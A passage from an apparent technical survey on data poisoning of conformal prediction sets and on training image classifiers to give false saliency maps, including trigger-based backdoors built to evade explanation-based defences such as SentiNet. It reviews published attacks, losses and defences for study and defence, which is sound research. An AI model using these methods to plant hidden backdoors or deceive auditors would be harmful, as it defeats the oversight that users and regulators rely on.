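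## Poisoning conformal prediction sets

Conformal prediction gives a set of labels instead of a confidence score, with a guarantee on how often the set contains the true label. An attacker who poisons only the training data can make the sets larger or smaller but usually cannot break this guarantee. Poisoning the calibration data can break the guarantee.

### How split conformal prediction works

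The developer divides the labelled data into a training set and a calibration set, trains a classifier on the training set, and then takes three steps:

1. For each calibration example, compute a score that is high when the model finds the correct label implausible. A simple choice is one minus the probability that the model gives the correct label.
2. Sort the $n$ scores and take the one in position $\lceil (n+1)(1-\alpha) \rceil$ as the threshold $q$, where $1-\alpha$ is the desired coverage, the probability that a set contains the true label.
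3. For a new input, compute the score of every possible label and output all the labels that score at most $q$.

With 99 calibration examples and a desired coverage of 90%, the threshold is the 90th smallest score. Suppose that score is 0.85. The set for a new picture contains every label the model gives a probability of at least 0.15. If the model gives ship 0.60, aeroplane 0.25 and truck 0.10, the set is ship and aeroplane.

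The guarantee is

$$P\big(y_{n+1} \in C(x_{n+1})\big) \ge 1-\alpha,$$

where $C(x_{n+1})$ is the set for a new input $x_{n+1}$ with true label $y_{n+1}$. It requires the calibration examples and the new example to be exchangeable, which means that every order of them is equally likely. Independent draws from one source satisfy this. The proof for 99 examples is short. Add the score of the new example's true label to the 99 calibration scores. If there are no ties, exchangeability makes every rank from 1 to 100 equally likely for the new score. The set contains the true label if that rank is 90 or lower, which happens 90% of the time.

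This probability is an average over all inputs. It does not promise 90% coverage for pictures of ships, or for patients over 70.

### Poisoned training data leaves average coverage intact

The proof does not depend on how the developer trained the classifier. The developer only has to choose a score function before looking at the calibration data. *Robust Conformal Prediction with a Single Binary Certificate* (2025) likewise notes that the guarantee holds regardless of the model's accuracy or the quality of the scores, although better scores give smaller sets.

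In an extreme case, poison might make a ten-class model give every label a probability of 0.10 on every input. The calibration scores and the threshold are then all 0.90, and every set contains all ten labels. Coverage is 100%, so the model passes any test of coverage, but the sets are useless. A developer who measured average set size would notice this, but would not notice a change in the sets of a few chosen inputs.

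The guarantee can still fail in two situations. First, Scholten and Günnemann point out that an attacker who knows the calibration examples could make the model behave differently on them than on new data. For instance, a model that had memorized them might give each correct label a probability of 0.99. The threshold would fall to 0.01, and many new inputs would get an empty set. Second, a developer might randomly split data that is already poisoned into training and calibration sets. The calibration set then contains poison too, and no longer resembles the clean inputs the model will receive in use.

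### Poisoned calibration data moves the threshold

If an attacker replaces ten of the 99 calibration scores with infinite ones, only 89 genuine scores remain. The threshold, which is the 90th smallest score, is then infinite, and every prediction set contains all the labels. With nine replacements, the threshold would still be finite, because it would be the largest of the 90 genuine scores.

A score based on probabilities cannot exceed 1, but wrong labels have nearly the same effect. If the attacker gives ten examples wrong labels to which the model assigns a probability of 0.001, the threshold can rise to 0.999. The prediction set then includes every label with a probability of at least 0.001.

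Larger sets do not violate the guarantee, which only sets a minimum for coverage. To violate it, the attacker has to lower the threshold. Replacing the ten highest scores with zeros lowers the threshold to the 80th smallest original score, and coverage falls to 80%. The attacker must choose which scores to replace, because replacing ten at random would lower coverage only to 80/90, or 88.9%.

*Split Conformal Interval Length under Huber Contamination* (Zhang, Zhang and He, 2026) studies random replacement in regression, where the output is an interval around a predicted number. It proves that the worst-case interval length is finite while the contaminated share of the calibration data is below $\alpha$, and unbounded once the share reaches $\alpha$. This matches the example of ten scores in 99. The paper's formulas also show that contamination can widen intervals far more than it can narrow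 them. If the model's errors follow a standard normal distribution, a clean 90% interval extends 1.64 to each side of the prediction. With 9% of the calibration data contaminated, the attacker can stretch this to 2.54 but shrink it only to 1.60.

Zhang and colleagues show that the effect of contaminated training data on the length of prediction sets grows at most in proportion to the contaminated share if the learning method is stable, meaning that replacing a few training examples changes every prediction only slightly. They prove this stability for a regularized linear model, but it is much harder to prove for a deep network. In their simulation with 5,000 training and 5,000 calibration examples, the error in length rose steadily with training contamination, but rose sharply as calibration contamination approached 10%.

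### Changing the sets of chosen inputs

The attack in *Data Poisoning Attacks against Conformal Prediction* poisons the training data to change the prediction sets of a few chosen inputs. Suppose a doctor treats a small set as a sign that the model is reliable and examines the other cases more closely. An attacker could shrink a patient's set so that the doctor trusts a doubtful prediction, or enlarge it to waste the doctor's time.

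This attacker cannot see the victim's network or training data and cannot alter inputs after deployment. The attacker does have similar data, trains a stand-in model on part of it, and uses another part for calibration. To widen the sets of target inputs $x_v$ with true labels $y_v$, the attacker would ideally choose poison that maximizes

$$\sum_v \Big( |C(x_v)| + \mathbf{1}[f(x_v) = y_v] + \mathbf{1}[y_v \in C(x_v)] \Big),$$

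where $f(x_v)$ is the model's top label and $\mathbf{1}[\cdot]$ is 1 if the statement in brackets is true and 0 otherwise. The set size rewards harm. The other two terms reward a correct top label and a set that still contains it, so that neither accuracy nor coverage gives the attack away.

None of these terms has a usable gradient. A label is either in the set or not, and the threshold is a position in a sorted list. The researchers therefore compare the target's scores directly with individual calibration scores and minimize

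$$\sum_v \sum_i \sum_{y} \max\{s(x_v, y) - s(x_i, y_i),\, 0\}.$$

Here $s$ is the score, $i$ runs over a share $1-\alpha$ of the calibration examples, and $y$ runs over the labels that the attacker wants in the set. If one of these labels, such as "truck", has a score of 0.95 and a calibration example has 0.85, the pair adds 0.10 to the sum. Poison that lowers the label's score to 0.93 reduces this to 0.08. The label is still outside the set, but the attacker can tell that the change helped. Another term keeps the correct label ahead of every other label by a fixed margin. An attacker who wants to shrink the sets reverses the comparison.

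To avoid retraining after every adjustment, the researchers estimate how the stand-in's parameters would move if poisoned examples $\tilde z_j$ replaced clean ones $z_j$:

$$\Delta\theta \approx -\tau \Big( \sum_j \nabla_\theta\, l(\tilde z_j) - \sum_j \nabla_\theta\, l(z_j) \Big).$$

In this formula, $l$ is the training loss on one example and $\tau$ is a small step size. The attacker then adjusts the poison until $\Delta\theta$ aligns as closely as possible with the direction that lowers the attack's loss, much as *Witches' Brew* aligns gradients to cause a wrong label. A more precise estimate of $\Delta\theta$ uses the inverse Hessian.

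The researchers also tried to make the poison work on networks with different starting weights by optimizing it against the worst model close to the stand-in instead of the stand-in itself. This improved the results by only 0.01 to 0.02 on the scale described below, less than the standard errors of the comparable measurements.

### How much the sets changed

The main tests used CIFAR-10 and 90% coverage, and allowed changes of up to 16/255 per pixel value, twice the usual limit in the attacks on robustness. The researchers tested each batch of poison on eight newly trained victim models and measured how much the targets' prediction sets shrank as a fraction of their original size.

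With 2% of the training data poisoned, sets from HPS, which is based on the model's probabilities, shrank by 48%, from 2.0 labels to about 1.04. Sets from RAPS, which adds up the probabilities of the leading labels and penalizes large sets, shrank by 54%, from 2.84 labels to about 1.3. A set that keeps the true label must have at least one label, so the largest possible reductions were 50% for HPS and about 65% for RAPS.

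Random noise of the same size also shrank the sets, by less than 0.32. The optimized poison shrank them clearly more, but part of that reduction may not be due to the optimization. Scholten and Günnemann found, with a different network, that ordinary sets on CIFAR-10 can average less than one label. Targets with two or three labels in their sets may therefore have been unusual cases whose sets would shrink after almost any retraining.

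The attack needs far less data than the attacks on certified radii and adversarial training. Poisoning 0.5% of the training set shrank HPS sets by 0.36. The attack also takes little compute. With 2% of the training set poisoned, the simple estimate took 19 minutes and shrank the sets by 0.46, while the Hessian version took about six hours and shrank them by 0.48. The two-step look-ahead method of Huang and colleagues took more than eight hours and shrank them by 0.38. On Tiny-ImageNet, the researchers widened sets instead, again by more than random noise did.

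They describe the agreement between the clean and poisoned models' labels as high and the coverage as similar, but show both only in graphs. This is weaker evidence that the poisoning left accuracy intact than the matching figures Rabanser and colleagues report for Mirage.

The table gives the reduction in set size under three existing defences against poisoning, with 2% of CIFAR-10 poisoned. MaxUp trains on the worst of several randomly altered copies of each image. Adversarial poisoning is a form of adversarial training in which the developer trains on poisoned examples made for the purpose. EPIC uses gradients to look for poisoned examples, then drops them. APS is the method RAPS is based on, and RSCP averages scores over noisy copies of the input to resist test-time attacks.

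| Defence | HPS | APS | RAPS | RSCP |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.46 | 0.47 | 0.54 | 0.49 |
| MaxUp | 0.34 | 0.32 | 0.49 | 0.26 |
| Adversarial poisoning | 0.39 | 0.28 | 0.41 | 0.24 |
| EPIC | 0.38 | 0.33 | 0.42 | 0.38 |

Existing defences removed between 9% and 51% of the effect, so the paper's conclusion that they are ineffective is too strong. Four of the twelve results are 0.32 or lower, close to what random noise may achieve without any defence. However, no defence restored the sets to their original size.

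### How average coverage hides harm to a group

The researchers say the same attack could also make coverage unequal across groups. Suppose an attacker targets 100 of 1,000 patients. If the prediction sets contain the true diagnosis for 45 of those 100 and for 855 of the other 900, overall coverage is 90%, but it is only 45% for the targeted group and 95% for the rest.

Calibration helps to produce this pattern. The developer sets one threshold for everyone, and it always brings average coverage to about 90%. If poison makes the model badly wrong about the small group, the threshold rises only a little, which lifts the other patients' coverage above 90% but leaves the targeted group's below it. Measuring coverage separately for each group would reveal the problem, if the developer knows which groups to examine and has enough labelled examples from each.

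Coverage can also fail without poisoning. In *Conformity Breaks Conformal Prediction* (2026), language models answered questions after seeing other models' answers. When all the others gave the same wrong answer, coverage fell from 90% to 73.9%, and it collapsed further on the questions the attacker had targeted. Average coverage fell because the other models' answers changed the test inputs, which were then no longer exchangeable with the calibration data. Poisoning only the training data doesn't change average coverage.

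*Enhancing Adversarial Robustness with Conformal Prediction* (2025) describes another test-time attack, which perturbs an input to enlarge its set.

### Splitting the data and taking votes

Scholten and Günnemann propose a defence, Reliable Prediction Sets, that protects individual sets as well as average coverage. They assume an attacker who can insert, delete or relabel a limited number of examples. Altering an image counts as one deletion and one insertion, however large the change. A set is coverage reliable if no such attack can remove a label from it, and size reliable if none can add one.

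To defend against training-set poisoning, the developer splits the training set into parts, trains a separate classifier on each, and bases a label's score on the share of classifiers that vote for it. The sum of an image's pixel values determines which part it goes into, so inserting or deleting one image does not move the others and can change only one classifier's vote.

To defend against poisoned calibration data, the developer splits the calibration set in the same way, builds a prediction set from each part, and keeps the labels that appear in enough of these sets. With 22 parts and a 90% coverage target, a label must appear in at least 18 sets. If each set contains the true label with probability 0.9 independently of the others, the true label appears in at least 18 sets about 94% of the time and in at least 19 about 83% of the time, so 18 is the highest threshold that meets the target.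 The sets are not fully independent, because they all concern the same new input, so measured coverage is better evidence than this calculation.

The defence protects size better than coverage because a label needs 18 votes to be included. An attacker can drop a label that appears in all 22 sets from the final set by removing it from five of them, so the certificate can tolerate at most four poisoned examples. The attacker would have to add a label to 18 sets to include one that appears in none.

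The table shows the results on CIFAR-10 with 1,000 calibration images.

| Data the attacker may poison | Number of parts | Measured coverage | Average labels per set | Poisoned examples | Sets certified against losing a label |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Calibration | 22 | 90.2% | 0.94 | 4 | Over 93% |
| Training | 100 | 90.7% | 3.18 | 4 | Over 34% |
| Both | 100 training, 40 calibration | 92% | 3.41 | 3 of each | Over 31% |

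With 15 poisoned calibration examples, over 87% of the sets in the first row still had a certificate against gaining a label.

An ordinary threshold also has some resistance to such small attacks. With 1,000 calibration scores, the threshold is the 901st smallest, and replacing four scores can move it no further than the original 897th or 905th. A label can enter or leave a set only if its score lies in that narrow range. The voting certificate is more conservative because it counts a whole part as lost if it contains even one poisoned example.

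Training poison is the harder problem, and the guarantee against it covers only four images, or 0.008% of the CIFAR-10 training set. The weakest version of the attack on chosen inputs used 0.5%, or roughly 250 images, which could reach all 100 parts. Voting might still weaken that attack in practice, but the certificate does not cover it.

The defence's main drawback is larger prediction sets. The average of 3.18 labels out of ten is more than three times the average without splitting the training data, so the defence has the same effect as an attack meant to enlarge the sets. On CIFAR-100, splitting the training data into ten parts reduced each classifier's accuracy from at least 70% to about 30%, and the average set grew to more than 42 labels. Starting from networks pretrained on ImageNet reduced the average to about 18 labels with 100 parts, but the guarantee then covers only the fine-tuning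 data.

Training 100 classifiers on CIFAR-10, each on a small part of the data, took 2.4 hours in total, slightly less than the 2.6 hours for one classifier on all the data. Computing the certificates took from under a second to about a minute. The developer must make training fully deterministic. Splitting the calibration data into $k$ equal parts also requires at least $k(1/\alpha - 1)$ examples for coverage of $1 - \alpha$, or 360 for 40 parts at 90% coverage.

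In 2026, Yang, Li and colleagues published another method based on splitting and voting, the Ensemble Conformal Predictor. According to Zhang and colleagues, it defends against a limited number of poisoned training or calibration examples.

### Protecting coverage with a cautious threshold

A developer who cares only about coverage can leave the model unchanged and raise the threshold. In *Robust Yet Efficient Conformal Prediction Sets*, Zargarbashi, Akhondzadeh and Bojchevski (2024) consider every clean calibration set that the attacker could have turned into the observed one, and use the most conservative threshold that any of these sets gives. The true clean set is one of them, so the chosen threshold is at least as conservative as the clean threshold and the coverage guarantee holds.

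If up to five of 99 scores may be false, for example, the developer takes the 95th smallest instead of the 90th. If nobody has tampered with the data, coverage is 95% and the sets are larger than necessary. If ten scores may be false, no finite threshold is safe. Zargarbashi and colleagues get smaller sets than this rule would by assuming a limit on how far the attacker can change each image. They use randomized smoothing to bound the resulting change in score, then find the threshold by integer programming. A similar calculation handles a limited number of wrong labels.

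Scholten and Günnemann note that their method does not cover inserted or deleted examples. It also does not protect against an attacker who wants larger prediction sets. Random contamination is easier to correct for. Zhang and colleagues cite an earlier result that a developer who expects 10% of the calibration data to be contaminated at random can secure 90% coverage by aiming for 91%.

Calibration data may also come from several organizations that do not want to share it, such as hospitals that each send a summary of their scores to a central server. A dishonest hospital can send false scores without touching anyone else's data. *Certifiably Byzantine-Robust Federated Conformal Prediction* (Kang, Lin and colleagues, 2024) addresses this threat with a method called Rob-FCP. "Byzantine" participants may send anything. Like the cautious threshold, Rob-FCP certifies average coverage and not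 individual sets. *Communication-Efficient Byzantine-Robust Federated Conformal Prediction via Partial Sharing* (2026) continues this work and aims to reduce how much the participants have to send.

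## Training models to give false saliency maps

A saliency map gives each pixel or other input feature a score meant to show how much it influenced one prediction. A doctor might use one to check whether a network that found pneumonia in an X-ray relied on the lung area. An attacker who trains the network can make its maps highlight irrelevant features while keeping most of its predicted labels correct. The main attacks of this kind require control of the training loss as well as the data, so someone who only contributes data could not carry them out.

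### Three families of saliency method

Let $f_c(x)$ be the network's score, or logit, for label $c$. The simplest map uses input gradients:

$$h_i(x) = \left|\frac{\partial f_c(x)}{\partial x_i}\right|.$$

If raising a pixel by 0.01 raises the score by 0.05, a gradient map gives that pixel a value of about 5. Gradient maps tend to be noisy. Some variants multiply the gradient by the pixel's value, and integrated gradients averages the gradient along a path from a blank image to the real one.

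Class-activation maps use the last convolutional layer, which divides the image into a coarse grid and records how strongly each learned feature appears in each cell. The most common version, Grad-CAM, gives cell $i$ the score

$$h_i(x) = \sum_k w_k\, a_{ki},$$

where $a_{ki}$ is the strength of feature $k$ in that cell and $w_k$ is the gradient of the label's score with respect to the feature. The grid is then enlarged to the size of the image, which gives a smooth but blurry map.

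Relevance propagation starts with the score at the output and distributes it backwards, layer by layer. Each unit divides its relevance among the units that feed it, in proportion to what each contributed:

$$r_i = \sum_j \frac{a_i w_{ij}}{\sum_k a_k w_{kj}}\, r_j.$$

Here $a_i$ is the activation of unit $i$ and $w_{ij}$ is the weight of its connection to unit $j$. If a unit with relevance 8 received 3 from one input and 1 from another, those inputs get relevance 6 and 2. The total relevance stays the same from layer to layer.

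### Why correct outputs do not fix the gradient

Suppose every input has two features, $x_1$ and $x_2$, and $x_2 = 0$ throughout the available data. The models $f$ and $f + c\,x_2$ then give the same output on every data point, so they have the same accuracy, calibration error and any other measure computed from those outputs. But their gradients in $x_2$ differ by $c$. If $f = x_1$ and $c = 100$, the second model's saliency map gives $x_2$ a hundred times the score of $x_1$, although $x_2$ doesn't affect any prediction on the available data.

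The gradient is correct, since the second model's output would change a lot if $x_2$ changed. The map misleads because $x_2$ never changes in real data, and readers take the map to explain predictions on real data. Multiplying the gradient by the input would remove the false score in this example, because $x_2$ is zero. It would not help if the data lay on $x_2 = 1$ and the attacker added $c(x_2 - 1)$.

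Anders, Pasliev and colleagues (2020) make the general argument in *Fairwashing Explanations with Off-Manifold Detergent*. They assume that real data lie on a $d$-dimensional surface, called the data manifold, inside a $D$-dimensional space. For photographs, $d$ should be much smaller than the number of pixels, because most combinations of pixel values look like static. Training fixes the model's behaviour only along this surface and leaves the gradient in the remaining $D - d$ directions unconstrained.

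Anders and colleagues prove that for any classifier and any target map, another classifier exists that gives the same outputs on the whole surface and whose gradient nearly matches the target map. The proof scales both maps to values between −0.5 and 0.5. In the $D - d$ directions off the surface, the new gradient matches the target exactly. In the $d$ directions along the surface, it keeps its original value, and the scaling limits each squared error to at most 1. The mean squared error is therefore at most $d/D$. For handwritten digits, they approximate the surface with 30 dimensions out of 784, which gives a bound of about 0.04.

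They illustrate this with a lender whose model gives gender a weight of 0.9 and income a weight of 0.1. The lender adds a third feature, taxes, which always equals 0.4 times income. Because $0.4 \times \text{income} - \text{taxes}$ is zero for every applicant, the lender can add 1,000 times that quantity to the score without changing any decision. The weights become 0.9 for gender, 400.1 for income and −1,000 for taxes. Gender's share of the gradient map falls from 90% to less than 0.1%, although the model discriminates exactly as before.

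An auditor could expose this model by testing an input that breaks the rule. For example, both models give a man with a scaled income of 0.5 and taxes of 0.20 a 72% chance of a loan. If his taxes are 0.21, the original model still gives him a 72% chance, but the altered model's score drops by 10, which reduces his chance to about 0.01%.

The theorem shows that such a classifier exists, but not that training will find it. To search for one, Anders and colleagues fine-tuned a copy $\tilde f$ of a trained network $f$ to minimize

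$$\sum_i \|f(x_i) - \tilde f(x_i)\|^2 + \gamma \sum_i \|h_{\tilde f}(x_i) - m\|^2,$$

where $m$ is the target map and $\gamma$ sets its weight. The target was a picture of the number 42. On test images, the maps had a structural similarity to the target of about 0.8, on a measure that equals 1 for identical pictures. A single model fooled the plain gradient, gradient times input and integrated gradients together.

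Anders and colleagues report that accuracy changed by about 0.2%. That fits their results on digits and small pictures of clothing, but on CIFAR-10 accuracy fell from 92.47% to between 91.53% and 92.08%.

### False maps on every input

The earlier attack of Heo, Joo and Moon (2019), in *Fooling Neural Network Interpretations via Adversarial Model Manipulation*, works on full-size ImageNet photographs. The attacker fine-tunes a finished network on

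$$L_{\text{class}} + \lambda L_{\text{fool}},$$

where $L_{\text{class}}$ is the usual classification loss and $\lambda$ is the weight of the attack. In the "location" version, $L_{\text{fool}}$ is the mean squared difference between each map and a fixed mask, which is 1 on the frame of the picture and 0 inside it. Another version lowers the scores of the pixels that originally ranked highest, and a third moves the map's centre of mass.

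Heo and colleagues computed all the maps at a late layer of the network. They counted a map as fooled if its loss passed a threshold, which they chose by looking at examples. The table gives the results of the location attack on 10,000 validation images.

| Network | Method attacked | Accuracy, before → after | Relevance maps fooled | Grad-CAM maps fooled | Gradient maps fooled |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
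| VGG19 | Relevance propagation | 72.4% → 71.8% | 87.5% | 0.8% | 66.8% |
| VGG19 | Grad-CAM | 72.4% → 71.5% | 5.8% | 89.2% | 0.0% |
| ResNet50 | Relevance propagation | 76.1% → 73.0% | 83.2% | 42.1% | 81.1% |
| ResNet50 | Grad-CAM | 76.1% → 74.2% | 0.8% | 97.3% | 0.0% |
| DenseNet121 | Relevance propagation | 74.4% → 72.5% | 26.6% | 35.7% | 88.2% |
| DenseNet121 | Grad-CAM | 74.4% → 73.7% | 0.4% | 81.8% | 92.1% |

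Across all versions of the attack, accuracy fell by 0.2 to 3.1 points. A customer who knew the original network's accuracy could notice a three-point loss, but might attribute it to ordinary fine-tuning.

Heo and colleagues also tried to swap the maps of two labels, so that the map for "African elephant" would highlight a fire engine. They trained on 1,100 composite pictures containing both objects and tested on 200 more. When they attacked relevance propagation, the swap succeeded on about 95% of the test pictures for VGG19, about a third for ResNet50 and none for DenseNet121. Making a map uninformative is evidently easier than making it highlight a specific wrong object.

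Fine-tuning could have taught the network to rely on the frame of the picture, in which case the changed map would be accurate. Heo and colleagues checked this with a deletion test on DenseNet121, using the attack that targets the highest-ranking pixels. They altered each image's pixels in a map's order of importance, starting with the most important, and recorded how quickly the label's score fell. With the original network's map, the score fell at almost the same rate in the original and manipulated networks. With the manipulated network's own map, it fell more slowly than when they altered pixels at random. The manipulated network was therefore still relying on roughly the same pixels as the original, and its new map was false.

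### A trigger that changes the map

If every map highlights the frame of the picture, anyone who looks at a few of them will become suspicious. Fang and Choromanska's *Backdoor Attacks on the DNN Interpretation System* (2020) made the false map appear only when the image contains a trigger. For pictures of birds, the trigger was a popular photo filter. For chest X-rays, it was the moiré stripes that appear when someone photographs a screen. A user could set off either trigger by accident.

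The attacker starts from a clean network with parameters $\theta_0$ and fine-tunes it with different losses for ordinary and triggered images. Apart from a common scaling factor, they are

$$\beta L_{\text{class}} + \alpha \|h(x;\theta) - h(x;\theta_0)\|^2 \qquad\text{and}\qquad \beta L_{\text{class}} + \|h(x';\theta) - m\|^2.$$

One loss trains the network to keep its original map on an ordinary image $x$, and the other trains it to produce a map on a triggered image $x'$ that matches the mask $m$, which again highlights the border. Both losses also reward the correct label. An untargeted version replaces the mask with a penalty on the pixels that originally ranked highest.

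The table gives the results for the mask. VisualBackProp is a fast approximation of relevance propagation that does not use gradients. For X-rays, the last two columns give the average area under the ROC curve, which is the chance that the network ranks a picture with a given disease above one without it.

| Network and data | Method attacked | Triggered maps fooled | Ordinary maps intact | Performance without trigger, before → after | Performance with trigger, before → after |
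|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| VGG19, birds | Grad-CAM | 99.5% | 99.4% | 80.6% → 79.9% | 76.1% → 73.7% |
| | Gradient | 79.1% | 94.6% | 80.6% → 73.3% | 76.1% → 71.2% |
| | VisualBackProp | 99.7% | 92.1% | 80.6% → 74.4% | 76.1% → 67.7% |
| ResNet50, birds | Grad-CAM | 99.8% | 99.8% | 81.7% → 82.3% | 78.6% → 77.2% |
| | Gradient | 43.5% | 90.7% | 81.7% → 77.7% | 78.6% → 75.9% |
| | VisualBackProp | 99.9% | 98.5% | 81.7% → 81.4% | 78.6% → 78.1% |
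| DenseNet121, X-rays | Grad-CAM | 83.7% | 99.9% | 0.837 → 0.837 | 0.818 → 0.820 |
| | Gradient | 75.0% | 99.0% | 0.837 → 0.822 | 0.818 → 0.810 |
| | VisualBackProp | 94.0% | 100.0% | 0.837 → 0.836 | 0.818 → 0.825 |

The attack on Grad-CAM barely changed accuracy on ordinary images, while the attack on gradients lowered it by 4 to 7 points on birds and still produced fewer false maps. Fang and Choromanska set a separate threshold for each network and method, again by eye, so small differences between the success rates mean little.

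They also reversed the scheme, so that the correct map appears only when the image contains the trigger. The model's owner could then use the trigger to give correct explanations only to selected customers.

### Changing the label and the map together

Ordinary backdoors tend to show up in saliency maps, because the network bases its label on the trigger and the map highlights it. Noppel, Peter and Wressnegger (2022), in *Backdooring Explainable Machine Learning*, set out to remove this evidence. Their loss for each training image is

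$$(1-\lambda)\, L_{\text{class}}(x, y) + \lambda\, D\big(h(x;\theta),\, r_x\big),$$

where $D$ measures how much the network's map differs from a target map $r_x$. For ordinary images, $y$ is the correct label and $r_x$ is the clean network's map. The attacker's choice of $y$ and $r_x$ for triggered images leads to three different outcomes:

- With the correct label and a chosen false map, the trigger changes only the explanation.
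- With a wrong label and a chosen false map, the explanation distracts an analyst from the cause of the error.
- With a wrong label and the map that the clean network gives the picture without a trigger, nothing in the explanation suggests that anything has happened.

To train on this loss, the attacker has to know how the map responds to each parameter. A gradient map is already a derivative of the network's output, so this requires a second derivative. Most image networks use the ReLU activation, $\max(0, z)$, whose slope is 0 for negative $z$ and 1 for positive $z$. A small change to a parameter can rescale the map, but the loss gives no hint of what would happen if a unit switched on or off, because the slope does not change until the moment it switches. Noppel and colleagues therefore replace ReLU during the attack with softplus,

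$$\frac{1}{\beta}\log\big(1 + e^{\beta z}\big), \qquad \text{whose slope is} \quad \frac{1}{1+e^{-\beta z}}.$$

With their setting of $\beta = 8$, the slope of softplus rises smoothly from 0.31 at $z = -0.1$ to 0.69 at $z = 0.1$, so the attacker can use gradient descent to change the saliency map. After training they put ReLU back, so the victim receives a standard ReLU network. Heo and colleagues fooled standard networks without describing any such replacement, so replacing ReLU during training may help but not be strictly necessary.

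Noppel and colleagues tested all three outcomes on CIFAR-10 with a 20-layer network that had 91.9% accuracy. The trigger was a white square with a black border, covering 16 of the 1,024 pixels. The false map in the table was also a square. The table reports their dissimilarity scores converted to structural similarity, the measure used for the "42" maps. "Propagation" builds class-activation maps from relevance scores.

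| What the trigger changes | Saliency method | Accuracy without trigger | Labels with trigger | Similarity of triggered map to its target |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Map only | Gradient | 91.8% | 87.1% correct | 0.83 |
| | Grad-CAM | 91.5% | 88.6% correct | 0.92 |
| | Propagation | 90.9% | 89.0% correct | 0.93 |
| Label, with a false map | Gradient | 91.8% | 100% changed as intended | 0.86 |
| | Grad-CAM | 91.7% | 100% changed as intended | 0.94 |
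| | Propagation | 91.7% | 100% changed as intended | 0.94 |
| Label, with the original map | Gradient | 91.9% | 100% changed as intended | 0.61 |
| | Grad-CAM | 91.2% | 99.9% changed as intended | 0.84 |
| | Propagation | 91.1% | 100% changed as intended | 0.78 |

Accuracy on ordinary images fell by at most one percentage point. Attacks meant to change only the saliency map, and not the predicted label, still lowered accuracy on triggered images by 3 to 5 points, and by 10 points in a version of the gradient attack that used squared error for $D$.

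Keeping the original map was the hardest task, because the target differs for every picture. The attacked network's gradient maps had a similarity of 0.61 to the originals with a trigger, but only 0.72 even without one. Noppel and colleagues judged that the maps still looked alike to a person.

A network can also learn several triggers. Noppel and colleagues used four coloured shapes as triggers and trained a network to produce a different false map for each. This worked for Grad-CAM and propagation-based maps. For gradient maps, it worked when the training loss used squared error, but when the loss used structural similarity, the maps had almost no similarity to their targets.

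The distracting attack also worked on an Android malware detector. The trigger was a set of ten rare web addresses, which an attacker can add to an app without affecting how it runs. With the trigger, the detector classified every malicious app as harmless, and the ten features ranked as most important were almost always the ones the attacker had chosen, all of which are common in harmless apps.

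Without the trigger, the detector's F1 score, which combines false alarms and missed malware in one number, barely moved, from 0.679 to 0.672. But the share of malware it caught rose from 70% to 81%, while the share of its alarms that were correct fell from 66% to 57%. Users would probably have noticed the extra false alarms, which the F1 score did not reflect.

### What the attacker has to control

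All four attacks include the saliency map in the training loss. Two of them, by Fang and Choromanska and by Noppel and colleagues, also add triggered images to the training data, but the images alone would not be enough because an ordinary loss has no term that rewards a false map. The realistic attacker is therefore the model's supplier, who controls the training loss, as with the language-model backdoor that raises uncertainty.

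An attacker who controls only the data can still change a saliency map. An ordinary backdoor makes the map highlight the trigger, but that map is accurate because the trigger drives the prediction. To produce a false map, the attacker would have to influence the gradient in directions that real data do not constrain. In the two-feature case, this would mean submitting examples with nonzero $x_2$ and labels that depend on it. These examples would look unlike the rest of the data, and the slope they produced would depend on how the victim trained the model. The four studies assume the attacker controls the loss, so they do not show how much weaker a data-only attack would be.

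According to intellisec's page *Dr. Maximilian Noppel*, Noppel's research group studied how an attacker can disguise an ordinary backdoor by manipulating the explanation when the model is used. Poisoned data can plant the backdoor, and a small perturbation of each input then changes the saliency map to hide it. The attacker no longer needs control of the training loss but must alter every input individually.

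### Comparing several explanation methods

An attack on one explanation method often fails on another. In Heo and colleagues' results for VGG19 and ResNet50, the attack on Grad-CAM did not change gradient maps. Noppel and colleagues also found little transfer, apart from a mild tendency for attacks to transfer between Grad-CAM and propagation. They suggest, but did not test, that a user could compare several methods and distrust a map that the others contradict.

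Fang and Choromanska had already shown that an attacker can fool several saliency methods at once by adding a term to the loss for each. On ResNet50, their joint attack with the border mask succeeded on 99.8% of Grad-CAM maps, 95.7% of gradient maps and 99.0% of VisualBackProp maps for triggered images. Accuracy on ordinary images fell from 81.7% to 80.1%. All three maps would highlight the border, so a user who compared them would find that they agreed. The joint attack lowered accuracy more on VGG19, where it fell from 76.1% to 66.2% on triggered images.

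Comparing explanation methods therefore helps only if the user includes one that the attacker did not anticipate. *Model-Manipulation Attacks Against Black-Box Explanations* (Hegde, Noppel and Wressnegger, 2024) describes attacks even on methods that query the model without looking inside it.

SmoothGrad, which averages the gradient maps of many noisy copies of an image, was harder to fool. Heo and colleagues could make its maps look convincingly wrong only by lowering the network's top-5 accuracy (the share of images whose correct label is among its five best guesses) by about 10 points. Because of the averaging, the attacker must control the gradient over a whole region around each image. Averaging would not help in the two-feature example, where the false slope is the same everywhere.

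### Detecting the trigger

Many backdoor defences look for inputs that change the label. Fang and Choromanska tested one of them, Neural Cleanse, which flagged none of their jointly attacked networks, because their trigger leaves most labels unchanged. Activation clustering, which is meant to separate triggered images from ordinary ones by the network's internal activity, failed in most cases. Pruning units with low activity did not reliably remove the attack before accuracy fell.

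Image denoising reduced the success of some attacks in Fang and Choromanska's experiments, although they conclude that no existing defence is effective. On X-rays, smoothing the images cut the success of the border-mask attack from 83.7% to 17.5% on Grad-CAM and from 94.0% to 15.7% on VisualBackProp. The average area under the ROC curve on ordinary images fell by about 0.02, to 0.819 and 0.817 respectively. Denoising worked less well against the untargeted attacks, which still succeeded on 74% of VisualBackProp maps. It did nothing against the photo filter used on bird images, which changes the colours of the whole picture and has no fine pattern to smooth away.

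False maps can also disable defences that depend on explanations. *SoK*, Noppel and Wressnegger's survey of explainable machine learning under attack, describes the expectation that explanation methods will help uncover backdoors. SentiNet, one such defence, uses Grad-CAM to find the region behind a prediction, then pastes that region onto clean images to see whether it forces the same label. Against an ordinary backdoor, a classifier trained on SentiNet's measurements told triggered images from clean ones at least 97% of the time. When Noppel and colleagues used the backdoor that keeps the original map, the classifier was right at most 66.4% of the time, where guessing would give 50%. In a picture of a dog, SentiNet cut out the dog's head instead of the trigger in the corner.

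Changes to the model may be easier to find. Noppel and colleagues observed that their attacks change the network's parameters more than an ordinary backdoor does, but a customer would need a clean copy of the network to measure the change. Heo and colleagues found that adding random noise to the parameters did not expose their manipulation, because accuracy fell at about the same rate in the clean and manipulated networks.

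### Keeping only the directions that data determine

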